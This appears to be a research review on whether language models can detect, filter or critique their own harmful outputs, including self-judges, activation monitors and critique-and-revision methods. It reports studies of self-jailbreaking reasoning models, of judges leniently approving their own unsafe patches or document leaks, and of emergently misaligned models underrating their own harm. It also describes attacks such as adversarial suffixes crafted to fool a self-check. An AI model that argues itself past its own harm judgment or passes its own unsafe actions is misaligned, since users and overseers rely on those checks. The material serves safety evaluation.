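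The experiment shows that some of the weights a model needs to write harmful text are mostly unnecessary for recognising harmful requests. This makes a self-judge more plausible, since a failure in one ability need not affect the other. The separation also appears to come partly from training. Across versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at successive stages of development, the separation became much clearer after developers trained the model to prefer acceptable responses over unacceptable ones.

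Recognition and refusal are harder to separate. When Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that support refusal, the models also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The milder of their two methods reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen flagged from 99% to 63%, and raised Llama's false-alarm rate from 2% to 39%. Someone who edits an open model so that it stops refusing may therefore also damage its self-judge. Yet the two abilities are not identical. After they deleted weights that support recognition in Qwen, it called 99% of the harmful requests harmless but still refused 81% of them when asked to carry them out. They could not repeat this in Llama, where deleting the recognition weights also damaged the model's general abilities.

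The deleted weights are necessary for much of the harmful writing, but they are not the whole mechanism, since a model with only those weights cannot function. Further training on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to write about harmful subjects, so pruning had not erased what they had learned about them.

Separate mechanisms for writing and judging can still make the same mistakes, because both are learned from the same training data. If that data misrepresents some kind of harm, the model may write harmful text of that kind and also judge it harmless. The pruning experiment could not reveal such shared mistakes because it tested plainly harmful requests, which the original models recognised almost perfectly. It also tested the models' verdicts on requests, not on text they had just written.

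### Looking for a hidden verdict

A model might represent a request as harmful even if its output doesn't show it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. They built a monitor called Latent Guard that reads this representation of harmfulness from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the representation were more reliable than the model's behaviour, the monitor could catch harmful requests that the model was about to answer.

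In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this by applying 38 ways of reading activations to 15 models, using harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded, reframed or wrapped in jailbreaks. Unlike the recognition tests above, their test controlled for false alarms. They set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

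Suppose the model refuses a share *p* of the harmful requests. Let *a* be the share of the answered ones that the monitor flags, and *b* the share of the refused ones that it misses. The monitor's advantage over the model's own refusals is then

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

The first term counts the failures the model catches, and the second counts the refusals it would have let through. The model is better at recognising harm than at avoiding it only when the first term is larger.

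The harm signal at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. But it caught fewer harmful requests than the model's refusals did, and a simple classifier based on word counts ranked harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. A signal read just before the response caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for refusals. Some of this gain came from refusals in unusual wording, which the automatic labelling had counted as answers. This signal also mostly followed the model's decision to refuse, and a signal that follows that decision cannot catch a request the model is fully willing to answer.

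These results come from reading activations rather than asking the model for a verdict, so they do not overturn the gap that Ding and colleagues found. They suggest, though, that some of that gap might disappear if false-alarm rates were equal. A model that flags every jailbreak but also many harmless requests may just be applying a lower threshold when it judges than when it answers.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

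Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can sometimes see a model recognise harm and then disregard its own judgment. Two groups have independently called this self-jailbreaking.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%, with no jailbreak in the prompts. Yet when asked whether the same requests were safe, reasoning models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Self-jailbreaking accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had acknowledged in its written reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

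The model's reasoning appears to weaken its judgment that a request is harmful, as well as override it. Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the activations of one model, s1.1-7B. One tracks how harmful a request seems to the model, and the other tracks its readiness to comply. They measured both before and after "self-jailbreaking" sentences, in which the model argued for answering the request. On average, the perceived-harm signal fell by 2.9 units and the compliance signal rose by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite each sentence until it no longer made such an argument, both changes were close to zero. Strengthening the perceived-harm signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence made the model refuse again.

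Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, distinguished self-jailbreaking from a failure to notice harm. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. One model judged whether each final response was harmful, and another judged whether the early reasoning had identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the reasoning model had identified the risk and then overridden its own assessment. The share was 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these overrides, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful answer. However, a model can identify a risk without judging its response harmful, and errors by either judging model would affect the figures.

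This seems to conflict with the close match between verdict and action that Chu and colleagues observed. Part of the explanation is that a model can usually act on its verdicts and still recognise the harm in most of the harmful requests it answers. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, recognises 99 of them as harmful and refuses 94. It acts on its verdict about 95% of the time, but it recognised five of the six requests it answered as harmful. The older models in the translation test also gave an explicit verdict immediately before acting, which left less opportunity to reason their way around it. The arithmetic cannot explain the behaviour of the models that Yong and Bach tested, which answered most of the harmful requests despite recognising nearly all of them.

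A model that ignores its own verdicts can still be useful for self-evaluation, because the software around it can use those verdicts to filter its drafts. A model that calls 95% of harmful requests unsafe and answers them anyway could be a useful self-judge, provided that it doesn't also call most harmless requests unsafe. However, Yong and Bach asked for their verdicts separately, without the earlier reasoning. A judge that reads that reasoning, or reasons at length before deciding, might accept the same arguments and pass the draft.

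Training can also close much of the gap by getting models to act on the harm they recognise. Mao and colleagues kept the part of the reasoning that identified the risk, rewrote what followed, and trained models on the result. For Qwen3 32B, the average rate of harmful responses across five safety tests fell from 40% to 6%, with almost no loss of reasoning ability. Yong and Bach needed as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to bring one model's refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking arguments, but the model no longer acted on them.

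### Asking the model to repeat itself

How well a model recognises harm also depends on how the question is worded. Unpruned Llama 3.1 8B had a false-alarm rate of 85% in Hu's tests and 2% in the pruning study. The two studies also used different items, so wording cannot explain the whole difference, but a model clearly doesn't have one fixed level of recognition.

In an early experiment, *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) suspected that yes-or-no questions about harm were unfamiliar to the models of the time. Safety training had taught those models to refuse harmful requests, but not to classify text. Their method, PARDEN, instead asks a model to repeat its own response word for word. A safety-trained model usually copies a harmless response accurately and refuses to copy a harmful one.

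The software compares the original with the attempted copy using BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words they share. A low score suggests a refusal, so the software treats the response as harmful. For Llama 2 7B, scores averaged 0.95 for harmless responses and 0.44 for harmful ones. The model needs to copy only the first 60 tokens (words or word fragments). Comparing just those worked slightly better than comparing the whole response, because small copying errors accumulate in long texts.

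Zhang and colleagues tested repetition on 484 harmful responses obtained by jailbreaking Llama 2 and on the model's answers to 552 ordinary instructions. They compared it with the kind of direct question used in *LLM Self Defense*, setting both methods to catch 90% of the harmful responses. The false alarm rate was 24.8% for the direct question and 2.0% for repetition, giving Youden indexes of 0.65 and 0.88. In the earlier example with 900 harmless drafts, the direct question would withhold 223 and repetition only 18.

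In the tests by Ding and colleagues, models were better at recognising harm than at refusing it, whereas here refusal was the better detector of harm. The two results are compatible because Llama 2 first wrote the harmful text in response to a jailbreak. The request to repeat the text omits the jailbreak, so the model can refuse as it normally would.

The improvement was uneven. On insults and threats, where the direct question already worked well, Llama 2's false alarms fell only from 1.8% to 0.4%. When Claude 2.1 judged Llama's responses to harmful instructions, repetition produced slightly more false alarms than the direct question at the same catch rate. Repetition relies on a model's existing safety training, so PARDEN failed with Mistral 7B, which had no comparable training and repeated harmful text as readily as harmless text. On harmful instructions, it had to flag every harmless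 response to catch 90% of the harmful ones. Newer models also answer direct questions about harm much better than Llama 2 did, so switching to repetition would probably help less today.

Many of the harmful responses that PARDEN missed looked harmless. When a user asked for fake reviews, for instance, the model wrote text that could have passed for an honest review. The harm lay in how the user meant to use the text, which a judge cannot detect from the response alone.

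## Is a model more lenient towards its own text?

Most of the recognition tests described so far used requests, or text that researchers had collected beforehand. A self-judge reads drafts that the same model has just written, and it may miss more harm in them for three reasons. It may favour its own text over text by others (self-preference). It may judge a text more leniently when the conversation presents that text as the model's own work (self-attribution bias). It may also have a blind spot, a kind of harm that it tends to write and fails to notice.

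A blind spot can make a model miss a larger share of the harm in its own text without any favouritism. As in the earlier banking example, a judge's overall miss rate depends on the mix of harms it faces, and a model with a blind spot writes a lot of the kind it misses. The model gives each text the same verdict whoever wrote it, so hiding the author wouldn't change the miss rate.

### Moving the text within the conversation

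*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text the same and changes where it appears, to isolate the effect of self-attribution. It tests ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats. In the fresh-context format, the text arrives in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the text and rates it in one reply.

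One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. The model wrote a patch (a change to existing code) and rated its correctness out of 10. Automatic tests determined which patches worked, and the table shows how well the ratings ranked working patches above failing ones.

| Format | Where the judge sees the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message | 0.99 |
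| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier reply | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the reply that also gives the rating | 0.89 |

The judge ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time with a fresh context and about 11% of the time in the same-turn format. The same-turn format raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working patches, so the judge became worse at telling them apart. If every rating had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed and a stricter threshold would have solved the problem.

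In a related security test, the researchers planted instructions in code comments for the model to do something unsafe, such as running system commands insecurely. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every approval was a miss. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work. If the miss rate of a judge that misses 4% of harmful drafts in a fresh context rose fivefold, 20 of the 100 harmful drafts in the earlier example would reach users instead of 4.

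In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Random variation would produce large changes in both directions about equally often.

### Saying who wrote the text

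Telling the judge who had written the text had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the judge, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale across these conditions. Anthropic's tests gave a similar result for its stronger models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

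Telling a model that it wrote something can still affect it in other tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models answered questions and then read arguments against their answers. They changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when told that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session. This test measured how persuasive an argument was, not how a judge rated a finished text, so the results don't conflict. They do suggest leaving authorship out of a judge's prompt.

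Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating code for harmfulness did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because the longer reasoning made the situation less like one in which the model had just written the code.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the bias

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of text by people or other models. Such a test can present the text as the judge's earlier reply, but the judge did not write it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. The lower figures in the table came from GPT-5 rating its own patches. A developer who relied on the fixed set would conclude that the format did no harm, and might choose a threshold that let through far more bad patches than expected.

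That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so it can't show on its own that authorship matters. But the researchers also had the models rate one another's patches in many pairings, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model judged its own patches. The models may recognise their own work, though the study doesn't establish how.

The bias did sometimes appear with text by others, including in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios. But in another test with fixed essays, seven of the ten models showed the opposite bias on average, rating the essays as more harmful when they were presented as the model's own. The shifts ranged from 0.15 points for GPT-5 mini to 2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. A test on fixed text can therefore give the wrong direction for the bias as well as the wrong size.

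Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the conversation and the draft into a new context before asking for a verdict. The filter in *LLM Self Defense* already used a fresh instance of the model, but it left out the user's prompt. A new context can include the prompt and any other evidence as material to judge. This takes more computation than a follow-up question in the same conversation, because the model has to process the text again instead of reusing computations it has already made.

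The tests were fairly simple and did not cover the long sessions in which coding agents often work. Few scenarios involved a model taking an extremely harmful action without being set up to do so. The researchers note that some of the actions in the computer-use tests did not come from the model that rated them, which may have made the bias look smaller than it would be in use. The size of the effect in a real system is therefore uncertain, but using a fresh context is a small burden compared with a fivefold rise in misses.

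### Choosing one's own wrong answer

A fresh context removes the cue that a text is the model's own work, but the model might still favour text it would have written. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an answer and explained it. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's in cases where only one of the two was right. The researchers asked for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept only the verdicts that agreed.

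"Harmful self-preference" means that a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, whether or not the text is dangerous. Of the five models in the main test, the stronger ones were better judges overall but were especially prone to favoring their own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate overall than Llama 4 Scout, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong. It judged its own answer to be better in 73% of comparisons, when it was actually better in 66%. The weaker models underestimated how often their own answers were better.

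A judge can show this pattern without being biased towards its own writing. Suppose it solves the problem again, always reaches its original answer, and picks the candidate that matches. Its judgment is then right exactly when its original answer was right. If that answer was correct in 66% of comparisons, the judge would be 66% accurate overall and 0% accurate where its original answer was wrong, whereas random guessing would be 50% accurate on both.

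Mahbub and Feng also found evidence that style plays a part. Judges were more likely to choose their own wrong answer if they could identify it as theirs (correlation 0.63). When the researchers replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong ones less often. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, so lower quality does not explain the change.

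The improvement was small. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on their own mistakes rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral Small, from 29% to 32% for Kimi K2, from 28% to 31% for GPT-OSS 20B, and from 61% to 64% for GLM-4.5-Air. The first three still did much worse than a coin flip. Across all nine judges, overall accuracy rose for six and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise, having the judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both candidates were in its own style. This made judges more likely to choose their own wrong answers, apparently because the two answers now differed only in content and the judges still agreed with their own mistakes.

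### How much of this is favouritism?

The questions a model gets wrong are often ones it finds hard, so it may also judge other models' answers to them badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge chose it. Only the difference between that rate and the rate at which the judge chose its own wrong answer counts as favouritism.

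Researchers reran four earlier studies, including Mahbub and Feng's, on 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and the rest reflected weak judging. Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing own inferior answer | Difference from control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
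| Llama 3.1 8B, reading passages | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading passages | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |

A negative difference means the judge was harder on its own inferior answers than on another model's. Larger models tended to show more genuine favouritism, as in the earlier studies. Asking judges to reason step by step did not consistently reduce this favouritism, and often increased it in the Qwen models.

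This finding is only partly reassuring, because a self-judge that has trouble assessing bad drafts can still pass them. Disguising the author or using a different judge of the same ability would solve most of the problem if favouritism were the main cause, but if the main cause is weak judging, the designer needs a better judge or an outside way to check the answer.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on single answers

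A filter usually has only one draft to judge, but these studies asked judges to choose between two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a closer equivalent, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets a single requirement. They measured how often the judge wrongly passed answers that failed a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 2 means that the judge misses its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

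Programs could check the requirements in two of the tests. One contained simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 on it, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. The other asked judges whether code would pass particular tests. Most ratios there were clearly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, even though 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts were right.

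Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to detect. They grouped the answers by how well all twelve judges had done on them, and GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three groups with data on its own failures. So difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it. A blind spot could explain much of the rest, since a model that misunderstands a programming problem may write faulty code and then accept it for the same reason.

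The evidence is weaker where the requirements are matters of judgement. In a test on 5,000 medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, after correction for its general leniency or strictness. Self-preference was stronger on requirements about emergency referrals and communication than on those about accuracy. Yet Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own failures than on other models', with a ratio of 0.71. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five language models, not from doctors, so any mistake the models share would go undetected. On the simple instructions, where the correct verdicts were known, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

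Two studies looked for favouritism in judgements of harm and found little. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, compared the failure rates that different judges assigned and found no strong preference among judges for their own model family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared verdicts by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on simulated mental-health counsellors. The two judges agreed no more often on counsellors from OpenAI than on those from Google. But for five of the eight counsellor models they agreed only about as often as expected by chance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. *CAREBench* is the better evidence, and it suggests that strong favouritism isn't inevitable when models judge harm.

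### Agreement is not correctness

A model that judges its own drafts to be what it was asked for can look reliable, because it seems to apply the same standard when writing and when judging. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this agreement for ten models and 491 concepts, ranging from medical conditions to rules of probability. The study asked each model to produce something with a given property, then asked it whether its output had that property. For instance, a model might be asked for a valid example of a concept and then asked whether its example was valid.

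A model's answers were sometimes inconsistent. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed attributes the line supposedly had, and then denied that the line had all of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 for giving and accepting a valid example but only 0.60 for lists of examples. A model's score on ordinary benchmarks did not predict how consistent it was.

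The researchers then compared consistency with how often models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. By the researchers' estimate, a consistency score 0.2 higher goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This may be because a consistent model applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks, so it misses the mistake.

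The link between consistency and mistakes is only suggestive. It appears across models but not across concepts within a single model, so a model's consistency on a particular medical concept does not show where its mistakes will be. The evidence therefore rests on a comparison of only ten models. Leaving out one of the tests, which asked whether a model would accept its own incomplete explanation, weakened the link considerably. A general tendency to say "yes" could also make a model look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig did not show that consistency causes mistakes, but their results give no support to treating self-agreement as a sign of accuracy. Repeated verdicts from the same judge call for the same caution, because they can share an error.

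### When the writer becomes broadly harmful

The problem is more serious when a model's behaviour deteriorates as a whole. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can cause this unexpectedly. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong trivia answers may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If the same training also changed the model's standards for judging, its self-evaluation could no longer be relied on to catch those harmful answers.

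In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether emergently misaligned models describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. To measure behaviour, they collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the worst one. They also asked the models, in four ways, whether they were harmful or harmless.

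Measured harm and self-rated harm had a correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. On scales from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for measured harm and 0.62 for self-rated harm. The corrective training reduced self-rated harm to 0.14, but measured harm fell only to 0.43. The scales are not directly comparable, since one uses the worst of ten answers. But the self-ratings clearly improved more than the behaviour did, so a developer who trusted them would have overestimated how well the training worked.

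Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that how a model describes itself depends heavily on its training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code and had each resulting model choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned system fit it better. The models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Over ten attempts at each test question, however, the security model gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the legal model to 92%.

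The models that described themselves as aligned also tended to pick an invented answer over their own harmful one when asked which they would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The risky-finance model, however, picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

A filter has to decide which drafts to withhold, and it can't do so from a model's self-description or its guess about authorship. In the most relevant test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to predict the harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, that an independent evaluator would give. All the models scored harmful answers too low and harmless answers too high, compared with GPT-4o mini's scores. Models that called themselves misaligned did not differ notably from those that called themselves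 aligned. The models made the same errors when they rated other models' answers, so leniency towards their own text can't be the main cause.

The misaligned models may have adopted laxer standards, but the researchers caution that a general tendency to score towards the middle of the scale would look the same. That tendency could leave the ranking intact, in which case a lower threshold would compensate for it. The average errors that Weckauff and colleagues report are compatible with a good or a poor ranking, so anyone using such a model as a self-judge would need outside labels to check how well it ranks.

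## Can self-critique remove harmful content before it is shown?

Self-critique involves more steps than filtering, which requires only a verdict on the draft. The model has to detect that its draft is harmful, say what is wrong with it, and write a better one, and it can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a model detects 80 of the 100 harmful drafts in the earlier example and repairs 80% of those. It repairs 64, and the other 36 reach users. Withholding every draft the model detected would have let through only 20. Revising does still give the user an answer, even when the model mistakes a harmless draft for a harmful one.

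### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

The best-known version of this loop is the first stage of Constitutional AI, from 2022. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The software then prompted the model to identify specific ways in which its response was harmful, and the model answered that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response without any harmful content, the model advised against the hacking. The software can repeat the loop on the revised answer, picking one of the sixteen written principles at random each time.

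The researchers wanted the revisions mainly as training data, but they also measured how much the loop improved the drafts. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences scored each draft and each of its revisions. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but when they read samples, the researchers found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. They also warned that the scoring model was less well calibrated at high scores, so the later gains are less certain. Using more principles did not noticeably raise the scores.

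Helpfulness scores fell as harm decreased. This drop is partly unavoidable, because the most helpful answer to a would-be hacker is also the harmful one. The revised answers rarely used a stock refusal and usually engaged with the subject, but the person asking about the wifi still did not get the instructions. On requests like this, removing harm is hard to distinguish from refusing politely.

Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their drafts without critiquing them first. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of smaller models but made almost no difference to those of larger ones. The largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, and its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. A large model therefore doesn't seem to need an accurate critique to make a draft less harmful. The instruction to remove harmful content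 may account for most of the improvement. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though inaccurate critiques would do this poorly.

The experiment tells us little about whether the model could notice harm on its own. The model was instructed to identify how the response was harmful, not to judge whether it was, and the requests had been written to provoke harmful responses. If the draft were harmless, the same instruction could lead the model to invent a fault.

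### Small models that no longer refuse

In a later experiment, *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) did leave the question open. They asked four small models to identify whether their answers were harmful and, if necessary, to recommend refusing. One of the models, R1-Llama, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse, so that any reduction in harm would come from self-critique and not from existing safety training. They did this by abliteration, which removes a single direction from the model's activations. Each model answered 90 HarmBench requests, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised its answer and rewrote it.

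The table sets the results beside each model's score on a test of everyday moral judgement, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Reduction in harm | Usual reason for failure | Moral judgement, before and after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | Largest, to zero in several categories | Missed the harm, or kept it and added warnings | 56.8%, 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large | Kept the harm and added warnings | 60.2%, 59.4% |
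| Gemma 2 9B | Small | Missed the harm | 73.7%, 71.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small | Missed the harm | 73.7%, 53.7% |

Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but did not remove it. For example, it added a warning to dangerous instructions instead of deleting them. Gemma and Qwen mostly failed earlier, when asked whether the draft had a problem. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful draft, which could make the revision more dangerous.

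Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that abliteration damaged moral judgement in Gemma and Qwen but left it intact in the Llama models. Qwen's results fit this explanation well, because after abliteration it almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Gemma's results fit less well, because it still scored higher on moral judgement than either Llama model. The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues offer some support, since deleting weights that helped a model refuse also made it worse at recognising harm. A developer would need to test an unmodified Gemma or Qwen to know how well self-critique works in it.

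The improvement came largely from refusals. The researchers instructed the models to rewrite an answer as a polite refusal if the request itself was harmful, which is usually the right response to a HarmBench request. In trials, they found that the words "if necessary" stopped the models from changing harmless answers, but they give no false-alarm rate. They also don't say who or what scored the answers for harm, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the differences in how the models failed.

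### Checking while the model writes

The software can also check a draft before it is complete. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, it pauses every 32 tokens, places the text so far in a sentence about whether it is harmless or harmful, and compares the probabilities the model gives to those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the software discards everything since the last check that the draft passed, and the model writes from there again or gives a safe fallback answer. Otherwise the model continues writing. The model never explains what is wrong, so this method depends only on the model detecting the harm and finding a better continuation.

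The table shows the percentage of attempts that still produced a harmful answer. HExPHI is a collection of harmful requests, and the other rows list ways of disguising such requests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: no check | One check | Checks to the end | Qwen 2.5 7B: no check | One check | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HExPHI | 77.5 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 44.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| AutoDAN | 72.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
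| ReNeLLM | 80.5 | 65.8 | 23.9 | 47.2 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4 | 92.3 | 60.5 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 30.2 |
| Language games | 88.6 | 85.2 | 46.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 84.8 |

A single check stopped most harmful answers to HExPHI and AutoDAN. Repeated checks caught many more harmful answers to ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon than a single check did, perhaps because a disguised answer looks innocent at first. The published example of the method ends in a refusal, so much of the gain probably comes from refusing partway through an answer rather than turning it into a useful one.

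Repeated checks can also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, and the errors were independent, ten checks would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless answers. The real figure should be lower, because successive checks read much of the same text. The method did little damage on ordinary tasks. With checks continuing to the end of each answer, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 79.8% to 80.7% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 57.2%. But mathematics and summaries of everyday chats rarely look dangerous, so these tests don't measure how often the method would interrupt a harmless answer about a topic like poisons.

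Each check also takes time, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate how many checks an answer would need. With this network, Llama took about 4,000 seconds to work through a set of harmless summaries, compared with 4,822 seconds with one fixed check. Attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 8% of the time with the network and 10% with the fixed check.

### Checking the finished answer

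The simplest method is to have the model judge its finished answer and to withhold any answer judged harmful. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested this against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that an algorithm generates to make a model comply. With a suffix attached to 100 harmful requests, Vicuna 7B complied with 95% and Llama 2 with 45%. When each model judged its own answers without seeing the requests, the share that got through fell to 0% for Vicuna and 1% for Llama 2.

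Brown and colleagues used a crude measure that counted any answer without refusal words as harmful, so a useless answer counted the same as a dangerous one. The filter replaces a flagged answer with a refusal, so every flag on a harmful request counts as a success by this measure.

A judge that read the request instead of the answer did even better, stopping every attack on these two models, but it may have been reacting to the adversarial suffix. Vicuna and Llama 2 flagged at most 2% of plain harmless requests, but flagged all of them once the researchers added a suffix. A judge that reads only the answer doesn't normally see the suffix, so its success is better evidence that these models could recognise the harmful content they had just written.

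An attacker can show a suffix to a judge that reads only the answer by telling the model to copy the suffix into its answer. With a suffix designed to mislead Vicuna's judge, 67% of attacks produced a harmful answer, and the judge stopped none of them. When the judge also read the request, it reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 21%.

More recent tests on somewhat newer models give much weaker results. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) combined a self-check with instructions that remind the model of its safety obligations and tell it to treat the user's message as data. In the self-check, the same model read its finished answer in a new context, without the request, and judged whether it was harmful. They kept the blocked answers and scored them with a HarmBench classifier, so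 the effect of the check can be separated from that of the instructions.

The false-alarm test used 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The counts and rates below come from calculations based on the published percentages. The false-alarm rate covers only the harmless requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
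|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 300 requests, before the check | 55 | 18 |
| Harmful answers after the check | 29 | 12 |
| Miss rate, *m* | 53% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate, *r* | 7% | 2% |
| Youden index, *J* | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Both models missed more than half of their own harmful answers. The older Llama 2 did much better in *LLM Self Defense*, but that paper used explicitly harmful responses picked by hand. The harmful answers here had already got past the model's safety training and the extra instructions, so they were probably harder to recognise. The exact rates are uncertain because Llama's miss rate is based on only 18 answers, and some apparent misses may be classifier errors.

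The check added few unnecessary refusals. The complete defence wrongly refused 19.6% of the harmless requests on Qwen and 25.6% on Llama, up from 9.6% and 8.0%, but the added instructions caused most of the increase. The check also takes little compute, since the model reads the answer once and writes a single word.

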